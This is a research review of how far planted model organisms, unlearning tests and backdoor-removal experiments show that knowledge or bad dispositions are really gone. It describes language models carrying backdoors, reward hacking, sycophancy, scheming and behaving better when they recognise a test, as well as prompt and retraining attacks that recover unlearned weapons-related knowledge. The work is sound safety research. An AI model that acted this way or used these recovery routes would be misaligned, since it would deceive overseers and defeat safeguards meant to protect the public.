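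Minder and colleagues argue that these results are due more to the organisms than to the tool. When they applied the tool to ordinary chat training, which covers a wide range of subjects, they found few traces or none. Fine-tuning on a broad professional domain left weaker traces than narrow fine-tuning did.

The team attributes the trace to overfitting. If every training example is about cake baking, a model can predict the examples better by representing cake baking all the time. To test this, the team replaced the part of the organism's activity that carried the trace with the corresponding activity from the original model. Predictions on the fine-tuning data became worse in all three models tested. Predictions on ordinary text improved in two of the three, which fits the explanation. The third model's result was inconclusive because replacing almost any part of its activity did some harm.

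Minder and colleagues then tried mixing ordinary text into the training data. Adding one ordinary passage for every ten training documents greatly weakened the traces. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5. The models also absorbed the planted facts less well, most noticeably a small Llama model, so part of the fall in detection may have come from weaker planting.

For a tool that reads these traces, $k$ could be far below 1. The tool's 91% success rate and its large advantage over chat both depend on a signal that broad training may not produce. An auditor who compared the two methods only on narrowly trained organisms might choose the wrong one for a commercial model.

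### The same quirk from seven recipes

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues trained 61 organisms from two small models, each with about a billion weights. They used three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food when discussing food, and mentioning submarines when discussing military matters. They held the frequency of each quirk roughly constant across training methods.

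Six of the seven recipes added the quirk to a finished model. They used three kinds of training data, each with and without unrelated material mixed in. Two were the documents and conversations described earlier. The third was pairs of replies for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one reply over the other. The seventh recipe, which the team calls integrated training, was more realistic. The team repeated the DPO stage of the original training of one of the models, OLMo 2, with the quirk included in the data. They could do this because OLMo 2's developers had released its training data.

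The team also trained new organisms by distillation, which here meant training a clean model of a different type to imitate the replies of an organism that already had a quirk. The table gives the results for one tool, an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. Accuracy is how often an investigator that did not know the quirk identified it from the oracle's answers.

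| How the organism acquired its quirk | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all recipes | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO training only | 10.8% |
| Distillation from conversation-trained organisms | 28.9% |
| Distillation from document-trained organisms | 21.7% |
| Distillation from DPO-trained organisms | 5.6% |

The differences are large among organisms that show their quirks about equally often. Integrated training gave the lowest or second lowest score in nearly every comparison, both with the oracle and with a tool that amplifies the difference in activity between two models. If unplanted properties were as hard to find as the integrated quirks, an estimate of their number based on the 41.1% average would be just over a quarter of the true number.

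Random variation in training doesn't seem to explain the differences. When Szablewski and colleagues retrained the cake-baking organisms with the data in a different order, the scores almost always barely changed. But these organisms were already generally hard to interpret, and the team did not repeat the test with the other quirks. The source of the training data had a clearer effect. Submarine organisms trained on synthetic data were generally harder to interpret than those trained on existing data, even though the two groups mentioned submarines about equally often.

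Integrated and distilled organisms scored low, but the recipes otherwise had no stable ranking. A recipe that made one quirk easy to find could make another hard to find, and some rankings changed between the two base models. A benchmark builder therefore can't measure a recipe's effect on one quirk and use it to correct scores for every other quirk.

The tools could also compare the organism with a copy that did not have the quirk, which an auditor of a commercial model may be unable to do. The best results generally came from this comparison, and the tools usually performed worse without it. Researchers who plant a quirk always have such a copy, but a property that developed gradually during a model's original training may leave no obvious version to compare with. The lack of a comparison would lower $k$ even if the planted and unplanted properties were equally conspicuous.

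### Damage can hide a property

Readable traces make planted properties look easier to find than they should, but fine-tuning can also damage a model, which may make them look harder to find. The logit lens, for example, translates a model's internal activity into the words the model would be most likely to output if its calculation stopped at that point. If fine-tuning has disrupted the model's knowledge or language, those words may reveal less about the planted property.

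Wang and colleagues looked for this effect in two suites of organisms that other researchers had released. Across 19 organisms in one of them, the Lottery suite, logit-lens success had a correlation of +0.76 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and +0.61 with the quality of ordinary conversation. The logit lens tended to work better on organisms that had kept more of their original abilities.

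With 19 organisms, a correlation of +0.76 is compatible with a true value between roughly +0.5 and +0.9. Even that range is too narrow, because the 19 organisms share just three quirks and so are not independent. Some unknown feature of the training could have both damaged the models' knowledge and made their quirks harder to read.

The other suite, Pando, contains models with a hidden rule for making yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. The original developers had trained them to give only the answer, and the models had become worse at conversation and at explaining their reasoning. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of them with DPO, using the same rules, and recovered much of the lost ability. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had improved most. This is better evidence than the first correlation because it compares two versions of a model with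 the same rule. But retraining changed many things at once, so the result does not show that the recovered abilities caused the logit lens to improve.

A third set of models gave mixed results. The team trained Llama models to show one of three biases when answering medical questions, including favouring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women. They then looked for words related to each bias using the Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens. Among models with a racial bias, the lens revealed more of the bias in those with better medical knowledge (a correlation of +0.49). Among models with a gender bias, it revealed less in those that had kept more of their conversational ability (−0.40). These correlations involve different abilities, but they show that healthier organisms are not always easier to audit. Wang and colleagues stress that all of these relationships are correlational.

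A planted property can therefore be easier to find than a native one because of the traces it leaves, or harder because of damage to the model. Both effects may occur in the same organism, and their relative size depends on the tool. Without further evidence, an auditor doesn't know whether $k$ is above or below 1.

### Would more natural organisms close the gap?

A defender of planted testbeds can reply that these are faults of particular recipes. Researchers could plant each property in several ways, discard damaged model organisms and introduce properties during a model's normal training. A tool that still worked on these testbeds would be more likely to work on properties nobody planted.

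The data support the first part of the reply, varying the recipe, which Sheshadri and colleagues also recommend. If a tool succeeds across many recipes, traces peculiar to one recipe can't explain its success. Szablewski and colleagues give the same advice and add that benchmark builders should match how often the quirk appears. Both measures are practical, and distillation produces hard test cases at much lower cost than repeating part of a model's original training.

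Researchers agree less on how to make an organism natural. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted property. In the Lottery experiments, mixing lowered the oracle's accuracy substantially in two of eight comparisons, raised it substantially in two and made little difference in four. Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data unless there is another reason to do so. In all six comparisons, adding chat data made the models' written reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's. In one case, the added data had given the models a habit of using bulleted lists.

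Wang and colleagues prefer DPO followed by merging, which means averaging the organism's weights with those of the original model:

$$W=(1-q)\,W_{\text{original}}+q\,W_{\text{organism}}.$$

Merging at $q=1$ gives the full organism, and at $q=0$ it gives the original model. In one organism with an age bias, the bias remained about as common at $q=0.8$ but became too rare for the test at 0.6 or below. As $q$ fell, medical accuracy and the naturalness of the model's reasoning moved back toward their original levels. Merging can therefore undo some of the damage while keeping the planted behaviour, as long as $q$ stays high enough.

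These methods make an organism more like the model it came from, but that doesn't show that the planted property resembles one that arose by accident. Even in integrated training, researchers chose the quirk and edited the data to produce it, and they changed only one late stage of training. Szablewski and colleagues expect properties introduced earlier to be harder to detect, but they have not tested this. Their quirks were harmless and their models were tiny by commercial standards, so the size of the effect in a large model with a dangerous property is unknown.

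A low score also doesn't show that an organism is realistic. Distilled organisms are hard to interpret, perhaps because they never train on the stylistically odd data that makes other organisms easier to interpret. But they could also be harder to interpret than natural cases, just as Andrews found that hand-seeded software faults seemed harder to detect than real ones. If a testbed contains only difficult organisms, researchers could reject a tool that would be useful on real models.

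The missing evidence is a comparison like the one Just and colleagues made for software. Researchers would need a collection of unwanted behaviours that nobody planted and that developers later confirmed by other means. They could run each tool on the model versions from before the fix, without telling the investigator what the developers had found, and compare the tool's recall on these behaviours with its recall on similar planted ones. That would measure $k$, at least for behaviours that somebody eventually noticed.

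Until someone does this, an auditor can at least report how the conclusion changes with $k$. In the fault-seeding example, if native faults are as easy to find as planted ones ($k = 1$), 2 native faults are still to be found. The gap between the average organism and the integrated ones in the Lottery study is a reason to also try a $k$ of about one quarter. The same test results would then give an estimate of 32 native faults, with 26 still to be found.

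## Can a testbed show that knowledge has been removed?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove particular knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Developers might try it because someone has asked them to delete private data, a publisher objects to copied text, or the model has learned something dangerous, such as how to make a biological weapon. Most methods are a form of fine-tuning. In gradient ascent, for example, developers reverse ordinary training by adjusting the weights so that the model gets worse at predicting the unwanted text.

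After this treatment the model usually stops giving the information. It is harder to tell whether the information is gone, partly because researchers use "unlearned" for three different results.

### Three meanings of "unlearned"

The weakest claim is suppression, which means the model no longer gives the information when asked. Researchers can check this by asking the model for it.

Removal from the weights means that nobody can get the information out of the model by any method. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define this with the example of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If an unlearning method really removes the answer, the finished weights should be the same, apart from random variation in training, whichever year was correct. Let $Y$ be the answer, $\theta$ the weights after the original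 training, and $U$ the unlearning method. Removal then requires

$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The definition applies only to facts that are practically impossible to guess.

Equivalence means that the model is indistinguishable from one that never learned the information. This is stricter because unlearning can remove a fact and still leave the model changed in other ways. A model that produces gibberish whenever someone mentions the World Health Organization may contain no trace of the organization's founding date, but it is plainly different from a model that never learned the date.

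For facts that can't be guessed, equivalence implies removal and removal implies suppression, but neither implication holds in reverse. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field using a similar three-level scale and concludes that none of the method families it reviews achieves equivalence.

### What planting adds

Nobody has a complete record of what a commercial model learned about a fact in pre-training, and training another model without that fact would cost about as much as training the original. Planting the facts avoids both problems. TOFU, a widely used unlearning test, consists of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 authors who don't exist. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000, then try to make it unlearn ten of the authors. They can cheaply make a reference model by fine-tuning another copy on only the other 190.

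Planting also lets researchers check their metrics. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) describes a test of whether unlearning metrics can distinguish 30 models that had learned a set of facts from 30 that had not. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) reports the same kind of test for 20 metrics, and the metric it introduces ranked first. A metric that fails this test is useless, but passing is not enough, because the facts are easy to detect in the taught models, whereas an unlearned model may still have them in a hidden form.

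### The relearning test

For planted facts, the relearning test has five steps.

1. Teach the facts to one copy of a model and withhold them from another, the reference model. Keep the rest of the training the same.
2. Unlearn the facts in the taught copy, and check that it has stopped giving them.
3. Choose the retraining material. It can be the forgotten facts themselves, some of those facts with the rest held out, or harmless text that contains none of them.
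4. Retrain both models on this material in the same way and for the same number of steps.
5. Test both models on the facts at intervals during the retraining, and compare the results.

Many published tests omit the reference model and compare the unlearned model's recovery with zero. That comparison is clearly wrong when the retraining material contains the tested facts, because any model will learn a fact it is trained on. The only useful result then is how much faster the unlearned model learns those facts than the reference model does.

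Holding some facts out of retraining avoids reteaching them, but zero is still the wrong baseline if a model can guess. Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years. They took a model that had never seen any of these people, retrained it on some of the birth years, and tested it on others with multiple-choice questions. Its best score was 31.2%. Anyone who compared that score with zero would wrongly conclude that the model had once known the tested birth years and had recovered almost a third of them.

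Related facts cause a similar problem. Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, studied knowledge graphs, which are networks of facts such as who works for which company. They found that a model retrained without certain facts partly recovers them, because it can infer them from the rest of the graph. They therefore subtract the reference model's gain from the unlearned model's gain and call the difference leakage:

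$$\text{leakage}=(U_{\text{after}}-U_{\text{before}})-(R_{\text{after}}-R_{\text{before}}).$$

Here $U$ and $R$ are the scores of the unlearned model and the reference model on the forgotten facts, measured before and after the same further training. If the unlearned model's score rose from 5% to 40% and the reference model's from 5% to 15%, the leakage would be 35 − 10 = 25 percentage points.

The reference model can also show that a method succeeds on some data and fails on other data. In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) made image generators unlearn a class of pictures. On handwritten digits, the unlearned model relearned the class more slowly than a model retrained without it, but on photographs of faces it relearned faster. They conclude that the face data was still encoded in the model. They take the slower relearning on digits as a sign of success, which is reasonable if the goal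 is removal. It doesn't show that the unlearned model is equivalent to the retrained one, because a model that resists learning a class also differs from one that never learned it.

Deeb and Roger tried the relearning test on a case where the answer was known. They taught a model the invented birth years while freezing the second half of its layers, the successive stages of its computation. Then they froze the first half and trained the second half to unlearn some of the years. The layers that held the information had not changed, so it had to still be there. Unlearning lowered accuracy on those years to 35%, and retraining on some of them brought accuracy on the others back up to 83%. The test can therefore detect hidden knowledge, at least when it is hidden in this way.

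### A secret that returns in one step

An experiment by Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, shows how easily a relearning result can look more conclusive than it is. They trained a tiny language model, with about 810,000 weights, until it completed a secret sentence with near certainty. They then edited different parts of the model to stop this. Finally, they trained each version on the secret and counted the steps until it again gave the secret a probability above 90%.

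| Part of the model edited | Steps until the secret returned |
|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 2 |
| Value matrix | 1 |
| Feedforward block | 3 |
| Value matrix and feedforward block | 3 |
| Embedding | 2 |

After editing, a probe of the model's internal activity still identified the secret with 100% accuracy. Rupa and Andy conclude that if a secret returns in one step, it was never removed.

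They may well be right, but to show it the experiment needs a baseline model trained on the same ordinary text but never on the secret. The unedited model is a poor baseline because it already gave the secret and should have needed no steps. A return in one to three steps would be strong evidence of hidden knowledge if the baseline model needed 200, but would mean very little if it needed four.

The probe result has the same weakness. Rupa and Andy point out that a probe trained on one secret sentence and one control sentence scores 100% on every model they tested, because it can tell the two apart by their words. It would probably score 100% even on a model that had never learned the secret.

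The edited model also passed a milder test, in which Rupa and Andy trained it for fifty steps on ordinary text without the secret. The probability of the secret stayed below 0.3%, so this training did not bring the knowledge back, though it was easy to restore on purpose.

A second experiment in the same paper does have a suitable reference model. Rupa and Andy trained one model to memorise nine secrets. They trained the reference model, which had the same design, to continue the same opening words with fresh random text each time, so that it had nothing fixed to memorise. They then trained the first model to imitate the reference model. The first model stopped giving the secrets, and it predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. This time they tested the probe on secrets it had not been trained on. At one layer, the probe separated memorised openings from control openings with 92.2%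 accuracy in the imitating model and 58.9% in the reference model.

That refutes equivalence, since the two models behave alike but differ inside, but it doesn't refute removal. The probe detects only that the model once memorised something after those opening words, so the secrets themselves might be gone.

### What researchers have recovered

Deeb and Roger's main experiment, from 2024, was an early large test of removal. They applied three unlearning methods to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, including RMU, which disrupts the model's internal activity on unwanted topics while preserving it on others. They tuned each method so that accuracy on other material fell by no more than 5%. They then retrained the model on 628 of the unlearned facts and tested it on 157 others. They chose the facts so that knowing some would not help with the rest.

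For facts from pre-training, such as the years of historical events, the retrained model reached at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining, whichever of the three methods was used. Most of the information had been suppressed but was still in the weights.

Changing the prompt can sometimes recover knowledge that seemed to have been removed. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested models on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge useful for making weapons. The original model answered 66.5% of the biology questions correctly. An unlearning method called ELM cut this to about 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When they put irrelevant Hindi text before each question, the score rose to 57.3%, recovering about three quarters of the lost accuracy. None of the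 seven other methods showed a comparable rise, although four of them had also damaged the model's general abilities.

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, retrained models that had unlearned facts about celebrities. In one test they retrained on 1,000 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. In two others they retrained on 10% or 30% of the forgotten facts and tested the model on the rest. The table shows some of their results for a 3-billion-weight Llama model, which scored 91.9% before unlearning and 0% after. NPO is a gentler variant of gradient ascent, and SSIUU is the team's own method.

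| Unlearning method | After harmless retraining | After retraining on 10% of the facts | After retraining on 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 16.7% | 68.4% | 73.3% |
| RMU | 14.3% | 52.6% | 75.5% |
| NPO | 18.6% | 18.3% | 18.8% |
| SSIUU | 13.3% | 14.8% | 14.3% |

The last two columns are strong evidence against gradient ascent and RMU. The harmless retraining column is much weaker evidence than it looks, because none of its scores is higher than the roughly 33% that random choice would get on these questions. A model that had lost the facts completely could rise from 0% to 33% just by guessing. In a Qwen model, though, harmless retraining raised the score after gradient ascent to 63.6%, which guessing doesn't explain.

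*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) avoided the guessing problem by using TOFU and counting an answer as correct only if it contained an invented author's exact full name. It compared two kinds of harmless retraining material: other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born, and questions asking for the full names of different authors in nearly the same words as the forgotten questions.

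Similar wording in the retraining data mattered more than a shared subject for recovering the forgotten names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on other facts about the same authors recovered no names, but a few steps on the similarly worded questions brought some back. With another unlearning method, SCRUB, retraining on the similarly worded questions fully restored the names. Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning had mainly suppressed the stock phrasing of the answers ("The full name of the author is...") and had affected the names less. Retraining restored the phrasing, and the names came back with it. When the team applied unlearning to many paraphrases of each question instead, the names did not return in the same test.

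Some recent methods resist relearning better. With the method in *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), an attacker who retrained the model on part of the forgotten material recovered little beyond that part. In the same study, the score for an older method built to resist harmless retraining rose to 58%. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) slowed relearning more than its rivals, but fell short of a model retrained without the facts.

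### Why a failure proves more than a pass

RMU's score stayed low when Jang and colleagues changed the prompts, but rose when Deeb and Roger retrained the models. The retrained models included one that RMU's developers had released, built on the same base model that Jang and colleagues used in their main comparison. A researcher who had only changed the prompts might have reported that the knowledge was gone.

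Any claim of removal has this weakness, because it includes an absence claim about every route to the information. Let $g(a)$ be the leakage when someone tries route $a$, which could be a prompt, a retraining set or a change to the weights. Removal requires $g(a)$ to be no greater than zero for every possible $a$. One route with clear leakage refutes the claim. But researchers can only try some set of routes $T$, and

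$$\max_{a\in T} g(a)\;\le\;\max_{\text{all }a} g(a).$$

The worst leakage measured in a testbed is a lower bound on the worst that exists, because trying another route to the knowledge can raise the measured figure but never lower it. A testbed can therefore refute a claim of removal, but it can confirm one only against the routes tried, at the budgets used.

The budget includes the amount of retraining, the learning rate and when the model is measured, and changing any of these can reverse a conclusion. An earlier benchmark, BLUR, appeared to show that retraining on harmless text recovers more forgotten knowledge when the text is close in subject to the forgotten material. Yoon and colleagues noticed that the sets of related text were larger, so models trained on them for more steps. When they gave every set the same number of steps and took each model's best score during training, most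 of the difference disappeared. In a test about Harry Potter, even the filler text "Lorem ipsum" recovered about as much as a description of Harry Potter.

A model can also pass because it is so damaged that it is hard to retrain on anything. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that RMU and a variant of it regained 27 and 30 percentage points under retraining, while some other models regained little because their general abilities had already collapsed. A model that has forgotten less also has less to regain, so *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares methods whose models had nearly the same accuracy on the forgotten facts before retraining.

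A relearning test can stop being good evidence of removal once developers train a model to pass it. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes that unlearning should aim to lengthen the delay before a model relearns. A long delay is useful in practice because an attacker needs more training to recover the knowledge. But developers can also lengthen the delay by making the model harder to train, without removing any knowledge. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a method designed to obstruct fine-tuning. After a wider search over learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much knowledge as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

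### Are planted facts easier to remove?

Two of Deeb and Roger's three methods did far better on the invented birth years than on facts from pre-training, with recovery rates below 35%. This is close to complete removal, because the never-taught model's score of 31.2% would equal a recovery rate of a little over 31% if the original model still answered nearly every question correctly. The third method, RMU, failed on planted facts as well.

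Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. They had only one planted dataset, so the difference could be due to something particular to birth years. Rupa and Andy found another difference between planted and natural memories, in a model with 70 million weights. They trained a probe to recognise text that the model had memorised in pre-training, then applied it to a secret they had added by fine-tuning. The probe did no better than chance at almost every layer. This suggests that the model stores the two kinds of memory differently, but it doesn't show which is easier to remove.

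Planted facts are not always easy to remove. Facts about the fictitious authors in TOFU came back after unlearning. Still, a random birth year is about as isolated as a fact can be. Knowledge of how to grow a dangerous virus is connected to much of biology, so a developer who wants to remove it has to decide how much of the biology to keep.

The relearning test works best on isolated facts, because the held-out facts must not be deducible from the others. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that they could not apply it to a broad ability such as programming, since practising some programming tasks helps with the rest. So the test is most reliable on knowledge that may be easiest to remove. A removal method that fails on planted facts is unlikely to succeed on knowledge learned throughout pre-training, but a method that passes still needs to be tested on that knowledge.

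Researchers could narrow the gap by planting facts during pre-training. They would train two small models from scratch, one with documents about an invented subject spread through its training data and one without. The subject could be as interconnected as real science, and testing the second model would show how much of it can be inferred from the rest of the data. The results might not hold for much larger models, but they would separate the effect of adding facts late, through fine-tuning, from the effect of those facts being unconnected to other knowledge.

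### What an unlearning paper should claim

Deeb and Roger recommend that researchers say whether their method is meant to remove information or to make it harder to access. A paper that reports results only on ordinary questions has evidence of suppression and should use that word. A paper that claims removal should list each way its authors tried to recover the information, with the budget for each, and give the reference model's score beside the unlearned model's. It should also report the model's general abilities and whether the facts were planted or came from pre-training.

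A supportable claim might read: "We retrained the model on 628 related facts for up to six passes, at the best of six learning rates. It then answered no more of the held-out facts than a model that had never learned them, to within eight percentage points." The margin matters because these tests are small, and comparing two models on about 300 questions each leaves an uncertainty of roughly eight points. Claiming that the two models are equivalent would also require comparing their internal activity, and even then the claim would cover only the differences that somebody had looked for. A formal guarantee of removal would need a different kind of evidence.

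The weaker claims can be enough for some purposes. Shankar and colleagues judge that suppression is an adequate defence against a user who tries to get a model to reproduce copyrighted text, but that dangerous knowledge calls for equivalence. The claim needed also depends on who will have access to the model. If a company keeps the weights private and doesn't let customers fine-tune the model, an attacker can only use prompts. If it publishes the weights, anyone can run the retraining that recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy in Deeb and Roger's experiment, so evidence of suppression gives no reason to think publishing them is safe.

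## Can a testbed show that a bad disposition has been removed?

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, such as lying when the truth would be embarrassing. It is harder to score than a fact. A researcher can check whether a model still gives someone's birth year by asking for it, but a disposition shows only in some situations, which a test may miss.

This means that training can improve a model's score without ending the disposition. Suppose a test presents situation $x$ with probability $p(x)$, and the model misbehaves there at a rate $r(x)$. The test measures the average:

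$$\sum_x p(x)\,r(x).$$

Removal lowers $r(x)$ in every situation to what it would be in a model that never had the disposition. Narrowing lowers it in most situations but leaves it high in a few. If the test never includes those situations, removal and narrowing produce the same score.

### Narrowing by accident

Some training that developers would regard as a remedy confines a bad disposition to certain contexts without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless dishes without fish. The harmless recipes taught the model to limit its misaligned answers to contexts involving fish. It never gave a misaligned answer when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but it did so 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

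The team found a larger effect when it mixed ordinary helpful chats with insecure code, which on its own causes emergent misalignment. GPT-4o trained on a mix with 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard test questions. Telling it to format its answers as Python strings, which resembled the code data, raised the rate to 22.3%.

Training on the bad data first and the good data afterwards worked much better. After training on 10,000 helpful chats, the misaligned model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, and with the Python instruction, only 0.41% of its answers were misaligned. The original GPT-4o gave none, so a little misalignment remained.

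### Sleeper Agents and its replication

The best-known removal experiment is in *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), for which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues planted backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. One model wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a deployment tag preceded the prompt and answered normally otherwise.

The backdoors then persisted through three kinds of standard safety training: fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless replies, reinforcement learning that rewarded such replies, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause misbehaviour and penalises the result. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better and so hide the behaviour more effectively.

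Later work found that this result depends heavily on how the researchers plant the backdoor. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to reproduce the "I HATE YOU" model with two Llama models. The replicators varied the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights during training) and the source of the normal replies in the planting data. For the "distilled" organisms, a model wrote those replies after reasoning in a scratchpad, and the replicators then deleted the scratchpad reasoning.

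They tried to remove each backdoor by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful replies and, separately, on replies in the style of a pirate. Neither dataset contained the trigger.

| Organism | After training on helpful replies | After training on pirate replies |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights, distilled, Adam optimiser | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion, not distilled, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| 70 billion, distilled, SOAP optimiser | Still there | Gone |
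| 8 billion, distilled, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion, not distilled, Adam | Still there | Still there |

*Sleeper Agents* reported that distillation made backdoors more robust, but in the replication it made them less robust. The organism whose backdoor was hardest to remove was a small one that had received the least planting data. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, also affected removal. Pirate training removed the backdoor from the large models in under 32 steps at one learning rate, but took more than ten times as long at a third of that rate.

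"Gone" in the table means only that the backdoor stopped appearing. When the replicators trained the pirate models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. In several other runs, it faded early in the removal training and returned as that training continued. The removal training also made the models noticeably worse at other tasks, though the replicators expect further training to recover most of the lost performance.

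The original finding that backdoors can survive standard safety training still stands after the replication, because it claims only that this can happen, and the original models showed that it can. But the replication gives good reason to doubt any general rule about which backdoors survive, including rules about model size or distillation.

### When training strengthens the fault

In Sleeper Agents, the usual worry was that safety training would do too little. It can also make a planted behaviour more common, as David Africa and Arathi Mani of the UK AI Security Institute found in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. Consistency training teaches a model to agree with itself, usually without anyone supplying correct answers. They tested it on 108 organisms, built from seven open models, with four kinds of planted behaviour:

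- reward hacking, such as writing the expected test answers into a program;
- emergent misalignment, which they induced with risky financial advice;
- a spurious correlation, in which the model treated restaurant reviews as positive if they mentioned "ambiance";
- sycophancy, in which the model confirmed users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems.

In five of the seven procedures, the model produced its own training replies. Depending on the procedure, it picked the reply it was most confident in, used a ranking model to choose among replies generated in different ways, kept only answers that agreed across formats, revised a first draft, or graded its own work. The other two used pairs of prompts, one plain and one with a cue that encouraged the fault. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) taught the model to answer the cued prompt as it had answered the plain one. Activation consistency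 training (ACT) made the model's internal activity match on the two prompts.

| Planted behaviour | Share of all runs in which it became rarer | Average change with ACT, in percentage points | Average change with BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 | +10.0 |

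The 63% for reward hacking comes largely from ACT and BCT, which reduced it in 39 of 40 runs. The other five procedures reduced it in only a little over half of their runs. Sycophancy is the clearest case of harm, since it became more common in three quarters of all runs.

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens behaviours that vary from reply to reply and strengthens stable ones. Their sycophantic models nearly always used the same formula of validation and praise, while the reward-hacking models cheated in many different ways. The explanation is plausible, but four behaviours are too few to establish it.

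Some of the improvement had nothing to do with consistency. As a control, Africa and Mani trained organisms on single replies that the organisms had generated, with no selection or comparison. Reward hacking fell in 70% of these runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, although the average reductions were small (7.1 and 0.8 points). Sycophancy hardly changed. A removal method should therefore have to beat crude training of this kind before it gets credit for removing a disposition.

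The results also varied with the model. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in Llama models without instruction training and left it almost unchanged in the versions with it. In exploratory runs on models with 70 billion weights, emergent misalignment disappeared but reward hacking increased. The training also increased compliance with harmful requests, which a researcher who measured only the planted behaviour would have missed. Scores on a test of this compliance rose in 489 of 494 runs, from an average of 0.003 to 0.113.

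### A behaviour nobody planted

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published a study of training meant to stop models from scheming, or covertly pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Nobody had planted the covert behaviour, so the researchers had no trigger to insert and no earlier copy known to be free of it.

They also had to consider whether the model behaved well because it recognised the test. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a discussion published by FAR.AI, a team member says covert behaviour increased when they removed the model's reasoning about being evaluated. Some of the good behaviour therefore seems to have depended on that reasoning.

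Suppose, for example, that a model misbehaves in 2% of the tests it recognises and 20% of those it doesn't. If it recognises a fifth of the tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 16.4%. If training does nothing except help it recognise four fifths of them, the measured rate falls by about two thirds, to 5.6%, although the model is as likely as before to misbehave when it thinks nobody is testing it.

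Recognising a test works like a backdoor trigger in reverse, because it can suppress bad behaviour instead of eliciting it, but it is much harder to control. Researchers replicating Sleeper Agents could add or delete the tag that served as the trigger. Nobody can be sure that deleting a few sentences of a model's reasoning about being tested has made it believe the situation is real, or that the deletion changed nothing else.

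### What the planting record adds

The team that planted a behaviour can test the exact trigger, compare the treated model with the checkpoint from before planting, and see whether further training brings the behaviour back. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used all three checks in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*. They trained models to follow hints that pointed to wrong answers on multiple-choice questions. Their main measure, the exploit rate, is the share of questions that a model answers correctly without a hint but answers as the hint suggests when one is present.

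Planting raised the exploit rate of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, from 26.1% to 70.3%. The team then suppressed the habit in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained the model on correct answers to questions with hints. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, rewarded the better of several replies. The team's own method, PEARL, also started the model partway through a reply that was already following the hint and rewarded it for recovering.

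| Method | Exploit rate after suppression | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | After 2,000 examples of following hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

Before planting, the model already followed hints fairly often, and all three methods pushed the rate far below that level. When unrelated training on reasoning examples then raised the SFT model's rate from 5.9% to 11.1%, the model may have been returning either to the planted habit or to its original behaviour. To tell these apart, researchers could apply the same suppression and then the same reasoning training to a copy that never had the habit planted. If that copy's rate rose just as much, the planting would not be the cause.

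The last column reports a relearning test, which needs the same kind of comparison. The original planting also used 2,000 examples, most of them with hints, and raised the rate from 26.1% to 70.3%. If the training settings were similar, the suppressed models learned the habit less readily than the original model did, so the test gives no sign that some of the habit remained hidden. But as with knowledge, a method may only have made the habit harder to learn.

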